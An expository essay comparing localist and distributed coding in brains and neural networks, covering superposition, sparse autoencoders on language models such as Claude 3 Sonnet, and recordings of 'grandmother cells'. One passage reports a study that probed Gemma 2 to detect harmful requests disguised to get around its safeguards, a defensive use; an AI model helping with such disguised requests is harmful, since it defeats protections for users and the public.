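Superposition is only one of the ways in which a code can be distributed. In 1989 Simon Thorpe, later one of the defenders of localist coding, described four ways for on/off neurons to represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes there are 16 objects:

| Thorpe's name for the code | What a green square activates | Neurons for 16 objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
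| Local | One neuron for green squares | 16 |
| Semi-local | A neuron for green and a neuron for square | 8 |
| Semi-distributed | A pattern over the colour neurons and another over the shape neurons | Fewer than 8 |
| Highly distributed | An arbitrary pattern over all the neurons | 4 |

Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, argues that the codes differ in two separate ways, not along the single scale from local to distributed that their names suggest. Composition means representing an object by combining independent properties, and superposition means representing more items than the code has neurons. The semi-local code uses composition, the highly distributed code uses superposition, and the semi-distributed code uses both.

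The semi-local code is local for colours and shapes but distributed for objects, so it is both local and distributed, like the letter layer of the reading model. It can represent more objects than it has neurons without storing more features than neurons.

The two kinds of distributed code generalise very differently. Suppose an output unit learns to respond to the green square. In the semi-local code, half of this response carries over to any other green object or any other square, such as a green circle, because one of the two active neurons is the same. None of it carries over to a red triangle. In the highly distributed code, the green square might be 1100, the green circle 0011 and the red triangle 1110. All of the response would then carry over to the red triangle and none to the green circle.

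The code also determines which sets of objects the next neuron can pick out. The 16 objects can form 65,536 different sets. With the local code, a single readout neuron can respond to exactly the objects in any one of these sets, but with four on/off neurons it can do this for only 1,882 of them. The semi-local code makes it easy to pick out everything green, but not to pick out black circles and white triangles without also picking out black triangles or white circles.

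A counting argument shows why composition and superposition compete. Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 patterns. If any combination of features may occur, the neurons can represent only ten features, which already have 1,024 combinations. If features never occur together, the neurons can represent 1,024 features, one per pattern. If up to two can occur together, the limit is 44, since 44 features have 991 such combinations and 45 have 1,036. These are upper limits, and reading the features back out may take more than one layer.

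Plaut and McClelland credit distributed codes with both generalisation and a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Olah weakens this argument for distributed codes by pointing out that generalisation comes from composition and the large capacity from superposition, so a code that maximises one must give up much of the other. Plaut and McClelland's sparse codes are a compromise, but the figure of 2ⁿ patterns applies to a code in which similar things need not have similar patterns.

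### A catastrophe and a storage method

The older term "superposition catastrophe" and the newer term "superposition" refer to different things. The catastrophe is a momentary blending of two active patterns. Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues use the term, is a lasting arrangement of directions that exists even when only one feature is active.

However, this arrangement can lead to the superposition catastrophe. In the triangle, three active features produce the same hidden activity as none. In the earlier example of four words, the patterns 1100 and 0011 have the same sum as 1010 and 0101, so the four patterns span only three dimensions. That example was therefore also a case of superposition in the newer sense.

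Four other patterns, 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, span all four dimensions. Each unit takes part in three of the four words, so the code is thoroughly distributed. But if activations add up, every set of words has its own sum. The first two words give 2211, for example, and the last two give 1122. If units can only be on or off, both pairs give 1111 and can't be told apart. So sharing units among words causes the catastrophe only when there are more words than dimensions or when the units can't register a sum.

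The semi-local code has another problem when a red triangle appears next to a blue square. The neurons for red, blue, triangle and square are all active, but their activity does not show which colour belongs to which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. The toy model does not address it, because its inputs are lists of features that are not grouped into objects.

### How many features can be active at once

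Elhage and colleagues relied mainly on training small networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves results for a simplified version in which each feature is either on or off. The output only has to be positive for exactly the active features, so the triangle's half-strength output for two active features counts as a success.

With n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

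√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The lower limit for three features in two dimensions is 0.5. The triangle reaches this limit, so no other arrangement has less overlap. The limit stays below 1/√m however many features the network adds. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, 1/√m is 0.01.

One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every pair has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for an active one. A threshold of 4/7 therefore separates active from inactive features for every set of three. With four active features, the worst cases are 4/7 for an inactive feature and 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 for an active one, so no threshold works for every set. Ivanitskiy and colleagues nevertheless show a set of six that the network identifies correctly, because the positive and negative errors in that set partly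 cancel.

The gap between typical and worst cases widens in larger networks. With the best arrangements, the number of active features that a network can handle in every case grows roughly with √m, while the number it can handle for randomly chosen sets can grow much faster, with m/log n. A network could therefore work well on nearly all inputs but fail on a few combinations of features. Elhage and colleagues had found a related weakness in their toy networks. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors.

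The theorems show that a network can store features this way, but they don't show that training leads real networks to do so. They also assume that each feature is a single direction, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work in which some features have a more complicated shape.

### Does interference explain both results?

Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks that developed dedicated letter units when they had to hold several words at once, but not when they held only one. The toy model may show the same thing, that items can share units only if they are rarely active together.

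A rough calculation supports this reading. Each of the three positions had ten possible letters, so if all are equally common, a given letter appears in 10% of single words and in 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of six-word lists. In the toy model's terms, training on lists made the letters much less sparse. Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Those that did tended to get directions at right angles, while those that never did often got opposite directions.

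This reading leaves some results unexplained, though. Networks trained on single words had 200 hidden units for 30 letters, enough for dedicated units, yet they didn't learn any. A low risk of interference allows features to share units but doesn't force them to. The need to separate features doesn't by itself favour single neurons either, since directions at right angles to each other, each spread across many neurons, separate features just as well. Interference alone also doesn't explain why the networks trained on lists needed a large vocabulary before letter units appeared.

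In the toy model, features that occur together get separate directions only if there is room. With less room, the network places their directions close together, and with less still, it merges them into one. Things that always occur together may therefore end up sharing a direction.

Concept cells are also a problem for this reading. The patient usually associates the things that share such a cell, like the relative and the Eiffel Tower. If avoiding interference were the main pressure on these cells, associated things should be the least likely to share one. The toy model's method of fitting features into limited space could produce such overlap. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga's explanation, that the overlap stores the association, fits better because it predicts that learning a pair will create the overlap. The toy network must output each feature separately, so linking features does not improve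 its performance. Interference is a better explanation for neurons such as the one for cats and cars, provided cats and cars seldom appear in the same picture.

A direct test would be to train the recurrent networks on lists in which every letter is equally common but certain pairs of letters never appear together. If interference explains the letter units, the two letters in each of those pairs should often share a unit, while letters that do appear together should not.

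### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also be polysemantic in a network that has enough neurons for all its features. One cause is chance, because connections start out random and training may assign each feature to whichever neuron is most strongly connected to it at the start. If 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs will share a neuron, and the probability that no pair does is below 1%. If the two features in a pair rarely occur together, sharing causes few errors, so training does little to separate them.

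In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger report that initialising and training the toy networks differently made them monosemantic. They suggest that, at least in some cases, this does not reduce performance. In another comment, Redwood Research reports that some activation functions seem to produce more polysemantic units than others.

Another cause is rotation. Two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, so both neurons respond to both features. Olah calls this a trivial way for a code to be distributed, because turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis.

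Composition can make a neuron look polysemantic to an observer who is looking for the wrong features. A neuron for green responds to limes, lawns and some traffic lights, which seem unrelated to someone who expects one neuron per object. Arithmetic can have a similar effect. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Some of its neurons would then track x + y and respond when either number is large, although the network has only two quantities to represent.

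Similar spelling may be another reason that a neuron responds to unrelated things. In CLIP, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Both also respond to other things connected with each word's meaning. Goh and colleagues call these "conjoined" neurons. They suggest that the network could not tell the words apart early in training and kept the connection afterwards, though they haven't ruled out coincidence.

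These causes need different remedies. If the features' directions are linearly independent, a change of axes can give each feature its own axis. Under superposition, the network has more features than dimensions, so no change of axes can do this, and recovering the features requires a list of directions longer than the list of neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on a model's activations to learn such a list.

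## Monosemantic features: what dictionary learning recovers

Dictionary learning finds a list of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector in a network is close to a weighted sum of a few of these directions. The standard tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a larger network's activations as such sums. The directions it learns are far easier to interpret than neurons, but many researchers now doubt that they are the features the model uses.

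### From photographs to language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of small patterns that could rebuild patches of natural photographs, with only a few patterns used for each patch. Most of the patterns they found were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that drive cells in the primary visual cortex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the older idea that brains use sparse codes to a 1961 paper by Barlow. Dictionary learning, a method for taking distributed codes apart, therefore descends partly from Barlow's work, although he was the most serious defender of the importance of single neurons.

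Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give the general form of the problem. For a set of vectors x, find a dictionary D and lists of non-negative weights z that minimise

Σₓ (‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z))

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. R(z) is a penalty for using many entries, usually the sum of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Older methods search for the best weights separately for each x, which would take too long for a language model. An SAE predicts all the weights in one step.

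In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred SAEs partly because they worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model can probably extract any feature that the encoder can.

Gabriel Kreiman, one of the researchers behind the 2005 recordings of the Jennifer Aniston cell, later supervised Trenton Bricken's doctoral thesis at Harvard. The thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), includes the 2023 language-model paper as a chapter and presents sparsity as something brains and AI have in common. Another chapter describes networks trained to reconstruct small photographs from noisy copies. Some of their units came to respond to edges, much like Olshausen and Field's patterns.

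### Encoder, ReLU and decoder

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input, and each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes the activation of latent i from the activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's list of encoder weights and bᵢ is a constant. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, and a constant vector c:

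x′ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average of

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each direction usually has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

Suppose a network has two neurons and an SAE has learned three dictionary entries, with c equal to zero. The network's activation is (3, 4):

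| Latent | Direction | Encoder weights | Constant | Total before ReLU | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | −2 | 5 | 5 |

The output is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the input exactly. One active latent therefore represents the activity of both neurons. Latents 1 and 2 could also produce (3, 4) without error, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 7λ rather than 5λ. Training therefore favours using latent 3 alone.

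The encoder doesn't always find the best solution. For example, latent 1 alone could reproduce a network activation of (4, 0), but the encoder sets latent 1 to 4 and latent 3 to 2, so the output is (5.2, 1.6).

The penalty also makes activations too small. If latent 3 has activation a, the loss for (3, 4) is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest when a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is 4.5, even though 5 would reproduce the input perfectly.

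A top-k SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k latents with the highest totals and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, the SAE in the table would reproduce both (3, 4) and (4, 0) exactly. But k is the same for every token, even though some tokens have more properties worth representing than others. A later version sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so the number of latents used can vary from token to token. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers commonly choose a k between 32 and 150.

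Anthropic's papers call the latents themselves "features". This assumes that each latent matches a property the language model represents, a claim that researchers later disputed.

### Arabic script in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues first considered training a language model to have monosemantic neurons. They gave up because the loss used to train language models favors polysemantic ones. For example, a model with a single on-off neuron might have to distinguish four equally common contexts, each with a different next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model can predict that word with certainty but must give the other three words equal probability in the remaining contexts, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always splits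 the probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even though the model has no superposition.

They therefore looked for monosemantic directions in an ordinary model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and focused on the one with 4,096 entries.

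One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That proportion rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

A latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested the latent's effect on the model's output. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. The SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations, not the model's predictions, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the direction.

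No neuron corresponded to this latent. The latent's direction had coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude were negative. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers checked the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron in the layer and found only one example of Arabic script. Someone who examined the neurons one by one would almost certainly have missed the latent.

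The latent did not respond to all Arabic script, though. It missed the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another latent responded in exactly those places. When the model split an Arabic character into two tokens, this latent usually responded to the last token and a different one to the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern for apostrophes. One latent responded only to apostrophes, but not all of them, and others responded to the apostrophes in words such as "we'll" or "don't".

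### Rating latents against neurons

Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues chose it. To assess more typical latents, Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 412 groups of examples from a sample of 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their strongest activations. A score of 0 meant that he could not even guess what was represented, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

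This is a large difference, but it rests on the judgement of one rater, who was one of the authors. An automated test showed a smaller difference. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then used it to predict which output words that latent or neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

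The dictionary also left part of the MLP's work unexplained. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the benefit it gets from the MLP. With the largest dictionary, it lost 5.5%. The dictionaries therefore preserve most of the layer's contribution, but that doesn't mean researchers can interpret every entry.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

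A one-layer model learns little, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

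One latent in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all for references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred for other bridges and tourist attractions. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent was the most active on average in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. The Halle Berry cell showed much the same invariance.

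The researchers then clamped the latent; that is, they fixed its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. Changing an activation from f to g adds (g − f) × d to the residual stream, where d is the latent's direction. When they clamped the latent to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Clamping the latent to such an extreme value shows that its direction can influence what the model writes, but this is weak evidence about the latent's role at normal levels. Another experiment gives better evidence because its effect was more specific. One latent responded to code functions that add numbers, including those that add by calling another function. The researchers asked the model for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model normally answered 2, but with the addition latent clamped to five times its maximum, it answered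 3 and said that the function returned the sum.

As in the one-layer model, the latents mostly did not correspond to neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. On average, 100 random latents were again easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

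### From activations to computations

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how the model produced them. A transcoder is meant to describe that step as well. It predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input through a layer of sparse latents. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on MLP layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

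In 2025, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which latents activated which other latents and how they led to the model's answer. This comes closer to explaining the answer than a list of latents does. But the graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so it is accurate about the original model only to the extent that the two agree.

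### Tests on practical tasks

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if SAEs were a major advance, they should at least help with some practical task. They chose to try detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, even when the request is disguised to get around the model's safeguards.

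The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The DeepMind team compared linear probes with probes limited to between 1 and 50 SAE latents. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts to Google's Gemma 2 model and tested them on about 3,850 others with different disguises. They expected a probe with a few meaningful latents to work better on new disguises, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

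The linear probes were almost perfect even on the new prompts, and the SAE probes did worse. With five or more latents, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but less reliable on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations helped, but the linear probes still did better. The SAEs did help the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too.

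SAEs also did badly in other tests from the same period. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that simple methods did better than SAEs at steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen topic or style. The DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the team's broader move away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods it can test on objective tasks.

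Some researchers dispute what these results mean. Marks, who works on SAEs, argues that even a perfect dictionary might not make probes that use a few latents more reliable than linear probes. Another commenter on the DeepMind results suggested that a latent might represent the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the test's labels. If so, the latent could represent the model's concept accurately and still score worse. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

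A short calculation supports Marks. A linear probe computes w · x, where w is its list of weights. If the SAE's reconstruction is accurate, this is approximately

w · c + Σᵢ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

So a linear probe on the activations is nearly the same as a probe on all the latents plus anything the SAE has missed, and it will usually have an advantage over a probe limited to 50 latents. Its success here suggests that information about harmful intent is spread over many latents or partly missing from the dictionary, but the experiment cannot show which.

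Marks thinks SAEs are most useful when researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no labelled examples that isolate it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues stopped a classifier from relying on gender by switching off the relevant latents. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well on the same task, which makes the result less impressive. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, written by researchers who had reported negative results, accepts that more ambitious work on SAEs may be worthwhile but distinguishes this from the belief that current SAEs are great.

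### More than one possible dictionary

Another difficulty is that SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when researchers change only the random numbers at the start of training. Common and clear-cut latents tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. The earlier Arabic script results fit this pattern. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, they found an Arabic latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic latent. Arabic script is unusually easy to distinguish from other text, so its latent may be more stable than most.

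The type of SAE also matters, because Hindupur and colleagues show that each type can only recover features arranged in a certain way. A standard SAE assumes that a flat boundary can separate each feature from the others. A top-k SAE can separate features by angle but assumes that they all need the same number of dimensions. Some features break these assumptions. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Dictionaries can also divide the same concept more or less finely, and a specific latent can take over cases that a more general one should cover.

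Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE latents as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". They also note that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that dictionary learning can produce interpretable latents even without it. An interpretable dictionary therefore does not prove that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

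### Local over latents, distributed over neurons

Whether these findings support localism depends on whether we treat latents or neurons as the units. The code is distributed across neurons. The Arabic latent's direction involves dozens of neurons, and the neuron most similar to it also responds to other languages. The layer had only 512 neurons, so the 4,096 latents could not each have had their own.

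The code is nearly local when described in terms of latents. An observer can interpret the Golden Gate Bridge latent without looking at any others, which is Thorpe's test for a local unit. Up to 300 latents may be active on the same token, but this alone doesn't make the code distributed, because a token in context has many properties, such as being an English noun and appearing in a question about travel. The latents are local for properties and distributed for tokens, much as the letter units of the reading model are local for letters and distributed for words.

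Bowers's version of localism allows a unit to respond weakly to other things, so these responses are not a serious objection either. When the Arabic latent's activation is above a threshold of 5, the text is almost always in Arabic script. Coverage is a bigger problem, because Page requires every familiar item to have a unit that signals its presence. No single latent covers all Arabic script or all apostrophes, and harmful intent may have no latent of its own. By Page's definition, the dictionary is local for some items but not others.

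Page allows a unit to be a group of cells that work together, but he had in mind cells devoted to the same item. The neurons behind the Arabic latent also help to represent other things, so its direction is not a unit in his sense. A localist who accepted directions as units would have to give up the idea that each neuron is dedicated to one item.

Olah, at Anthropic, classes superposition as a kind of distributed representation. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, suggest that a small network with superposition approximately simulates a much larger and sparser one. In that larger network, each feature could have its own neuron, so the code would be local. Marks agrees with a more cautious view, raised in the discussion of DeepMind's results, that SAEs resemble clustering methods and don't reveal the true directions a model uses. If so, the local code would belong to the dictionary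 and not necessarily to the language model.

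## What a selective response proves

Localists point to cells that responded to one face or one person and to almost nothing else in the experiment. Their critics reply that a cell in a distributed code would often do the same, because an experiment covers only a small part of what an animal or a person can recognise. Researchers can only estimate how a brain cell would respond to things they didn't test, but they can try far more inputs on artificial networks, where they have also found other ways a selective response can mislead.

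### One cell in 850

*Sparse population coding of faces in the inferotemporal cortex* (Young and Yamane, 1992) reports recordings from the temporal lobes of monkeys. One neuron among 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland treat this as a typical example of the evidence for localist face cells, but doubt that it shows a cell for one individual. The neuron may have responded to some part of the face that was distinctive among these 27 but is common in general. Only a thorough test with altered versions of the face could rule this out.

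They also ask what the other 849 neurons represented. A localist would naturally answer that they represented faces the monkey wasn't shown. But if faces outside the test set could activate those neurons, some could also activate the selective one.

The finding fits localist and distributed coding about equally well. A neuron that responds to 5% of all faces has a 36% chance of responding to exactly one face in a random set of 27, so the result is weak evidence of a dedicated cell. The rarity of such cells doesn't count against localist coding either. If all 850 neurons were grandmother cells, each standing for one item on a list of 23,000 that included these faces, only one of them on average would respond to a face in the set.

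Young and Yamane themselves concluded that the population carries the information about faces, which is not a localist view. This information related to the faces' physical properties in the anterior inferotemporal cortex and to other aspects, such as familiarity, in a neighbouring area.

### From a hundred pictures to everything a patient knows

The same problem affects the Jennifer Aniston cell, which responded to pictures of Aniston by herself but to none of the 80 other pictures. If those 80 had been a random sample of the things the patient knew, the result would rule out only response rates above 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the patient knew 10,000 things, up to about 370 others could still drive the cell.

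A large sample of neurons allows a better estimate. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) used 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, a larger set of recordings from the group that found the Aniston cell. It defines sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a patient knows that one neuron responds to. A grandmother cell in a patient who knows *U* things has a sparseness of 1/*U*.

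They assumed that a neuron either responds to a picture or does not, that responses to different pictures are independent, and that all neurons have the same a. The probability that a neuron responds to exactly k of n pictures is then

C(n, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. Waydo and colleagues started by treating every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to work out which values were plausible given the responses. One neuron says little. Even an ideal grandmother cell, if its one picture happened to be among 100, gives a curve that peaks at 1%. They therefore combined all the neurons in a session, including those that never responded, and averaged the curves for the 34 sessions.

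The averaged curve peaked at 0.23%, and its mean was 0.54%. With a looser threshold for a response, three standard deviations above baseline instead of five, the peak was 0.70% and the mean 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that a is probably between 0.2% and 1%. To turn this into numbers of neurons and things, they assumed a billion neurons in the MTL and 10,000 to 30,000 objects that a typical adult can recognise:

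| Sparseness | Neurons active for one thing | Things that activate one neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.23% (peak) | 2.3 million | 23 to 69 |
| 0.54% (mean) | 5.4 million | 54 to 162 |

The often-quoted figure of 50 to 150 things per neuron comes from the estimate in the second row, and the figure of two million neurons per thing comes from the estimate in the first. Neither is wrong, but Plaut and McClelland, following a 2008 article by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, give the two figures together.

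A neuron can respond to many things and still look like a grandmother cell. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a patient knows, or 0.5%. In a test with 100 pictures of different things, it has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of responding to none, and so a 39% chance of responding to at least one. It has a 30% chance (100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹) of responding to exactly one. Among such neurons that respond at all, therefore, 77% respond to exactly one picture and would seem to be dedicated to one thing, although each responds to 99 others.

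Waydo and colleagues give several reasons their estimate might be wrong. Some of the neurons that never responded may have no part in recognising things, which would make the estimate too low. When the researchers left out half of these neurons, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. Other biases would make the estimate too high. The patients saw pictures of people and places they knew well, which may evoke more responses than less familiar things. An electrode in the hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, yet researchers typically identify only one to five. If the others are healthy neurons that almost never fire, the true figure could be much lower. Waydo and colleagues therefore advise treating their figures as an upper bound.

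### Are most of these neurons nearly silent?

Bowers objected that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all represent the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied in a footnote that this misreads the estimate, because the sparseness, a, is a proportion of distinct things. If each neuron stood for only one of the U things the patient knew, a would equal 1/U. A sparseness of at least 0.2% would then mean that the patient knew at most 500 things, which is far too few.

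Their reply is right if the list includes everything a person can recognise. But Waydo and colleagues mention that these neurons might instead signal how recent or familiar something is. The relevant list would then be the few hundred things that the memory system is currently tracking, so five hundred would be a reasonable length, and a neuron might respond to only one or a few of them. This would not support the localist theory, which needs a lasting unit for each familiar thing, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the length of the list.

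The assumption that all neurons have the same sparseness is a more serious weakness. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, the model with a sparseness of 0.54% predicts that about 16 units will respond to about 18 pictures between them. The actual averages were about eight units and 16 pictures. So half as many units as predicted responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted, as if some neurons were less selective than the estimate and the rest more so. Waydo and colleagues thought the model agreed very well with the recordings, given that sessions varied in size.

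In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin (2006) dropped this assumption and reanalysed the published recordings from 2005, in which 132 units responded to at least one picture. By their count, 51 of these units responded to exactly one of about 94 pictures, and the other 81 responded to two or more, with an average of 4.1. A population of neurons that each respond to 4% of pictures would explain the 81. But such neurons rarely respond to just one picture out of 94, so they would account for only about eight of the 51. Collins and Jin attribute the other 43 to a second population, about 95% of the detected neurons, that each respond to about 0.02% of pictures. For someone who knows 10,000 things, that is about two things per neuron.

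Collins and Jin then allowed for undetected neurons. If each electrode has about 30 silent neurons within range for every one it detects, and the silent ones belong to the second population, that population could cover 100,000 or more categories. They conclude that the recordings are compatible with grandmother cells, accompanied by a small population with a distributed code. A later analysis, *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), also concludes that the vast majority of MTL neurons are almost silent.

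The argument shows that an average can hide two very different groups, but its numbers are uncertain. In the 2005 study, 51 units passed the test for invariance, and eight of those responded to two people or to a person and an object. If Collins and Jin took their 51 from there, it is not a count of units that responded to a single picture, and the size of the excess is unknown. Their basic model has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three measurements, so its good fit does not test it. The recordings also cannot distinguish a silent neuron whose preferred picture was never shown from one that has nothing to do with recognising pictures.

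In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argue that distributed, localist and grandmother cell codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers should measure how sparse a code is rather than try to classify it. They also doubt that the whole brain uses one scheme. They think the evidence suggests that primary sensory areas may use distributed codes and higher areas may use sparser, more invariant ones.

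### Localist units that score as distributed

Measuring sparseness is a sensible way to describe a code, but it doesn't settle whether the code is localist. Page shows this with a simulated network built to be localist. He uses it to challenge the claim in *Representational capacity of face coding in monkeys* (Abbott, Rolls and Tovee, 1996) that the code for faces is "highly distributed".

Abbott and colleagues recorded from 14 face cells and used the responses to identify, with about 80% accuracy, which of 20 faces a monkey was looking at. Each extra cell added a roughly constant amount of information. Information is a logarithmic measure, so the number of faces N cells could distinguish with a little over 50% accuracy grew exponentially, as about 3 × 2^(0.4N). They reasoned that with grandmother cells the number would grow only in proportion to N.

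Page's network had 110 units, each storing a different face pattern. A unit's input was larger the more closely the face on display matched its stored pattern. The units inhibited one another, and the first to reach a threshold identified the face. Despite random noise, the network identified all 110 faces correctly in each of ten rounds. Page then "recorded" from up to 14 units at a time, always leaving out the unit that stood for the face on display, since an electrode would be very unlikely to hit it.

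The remaining units each gave 0.23 to 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 in the monkeys, and the number of faces Page could distinguish again grew exponentially with the number of units. By the reasoning used in 1996, 100 such units could represent at least 150 million faces, although the network had been trained on only 110. The units' weaker responses carried the information, as in Page's example of the great-aunt cell.

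Sparseness indices gave equally misleading results. One common index for a single unit divides the square of its average response by the average of its squared responses. A unit that responds to only one of 20 faces scores 0.05. But a unit that fires ten times a second for one face and six times a second for each of the other 19 scores 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, although a later stage with a threshold of eight would treat it as a detector for one face. Page's units averaged 0.85 on this index, and other researchers had taken values above about 0.60 to indicate a very distributed code.

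A population's responses can also be sparse without being selective. If the same five neurons out of 100 respond to every picture, each picture activates only 5% of the population, yet none of the five is selective for anything. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call this pseudosparseness. They measure it by the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli, which would be zero if each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98 in recordings from several regions of monkey cortex. Based on their model, they suggest that the main cause is that some neurons have much higher spontaneous activity than others. Studies that compare each neuron with its own baseline, as the 2005 study did, avoid much of this problem.

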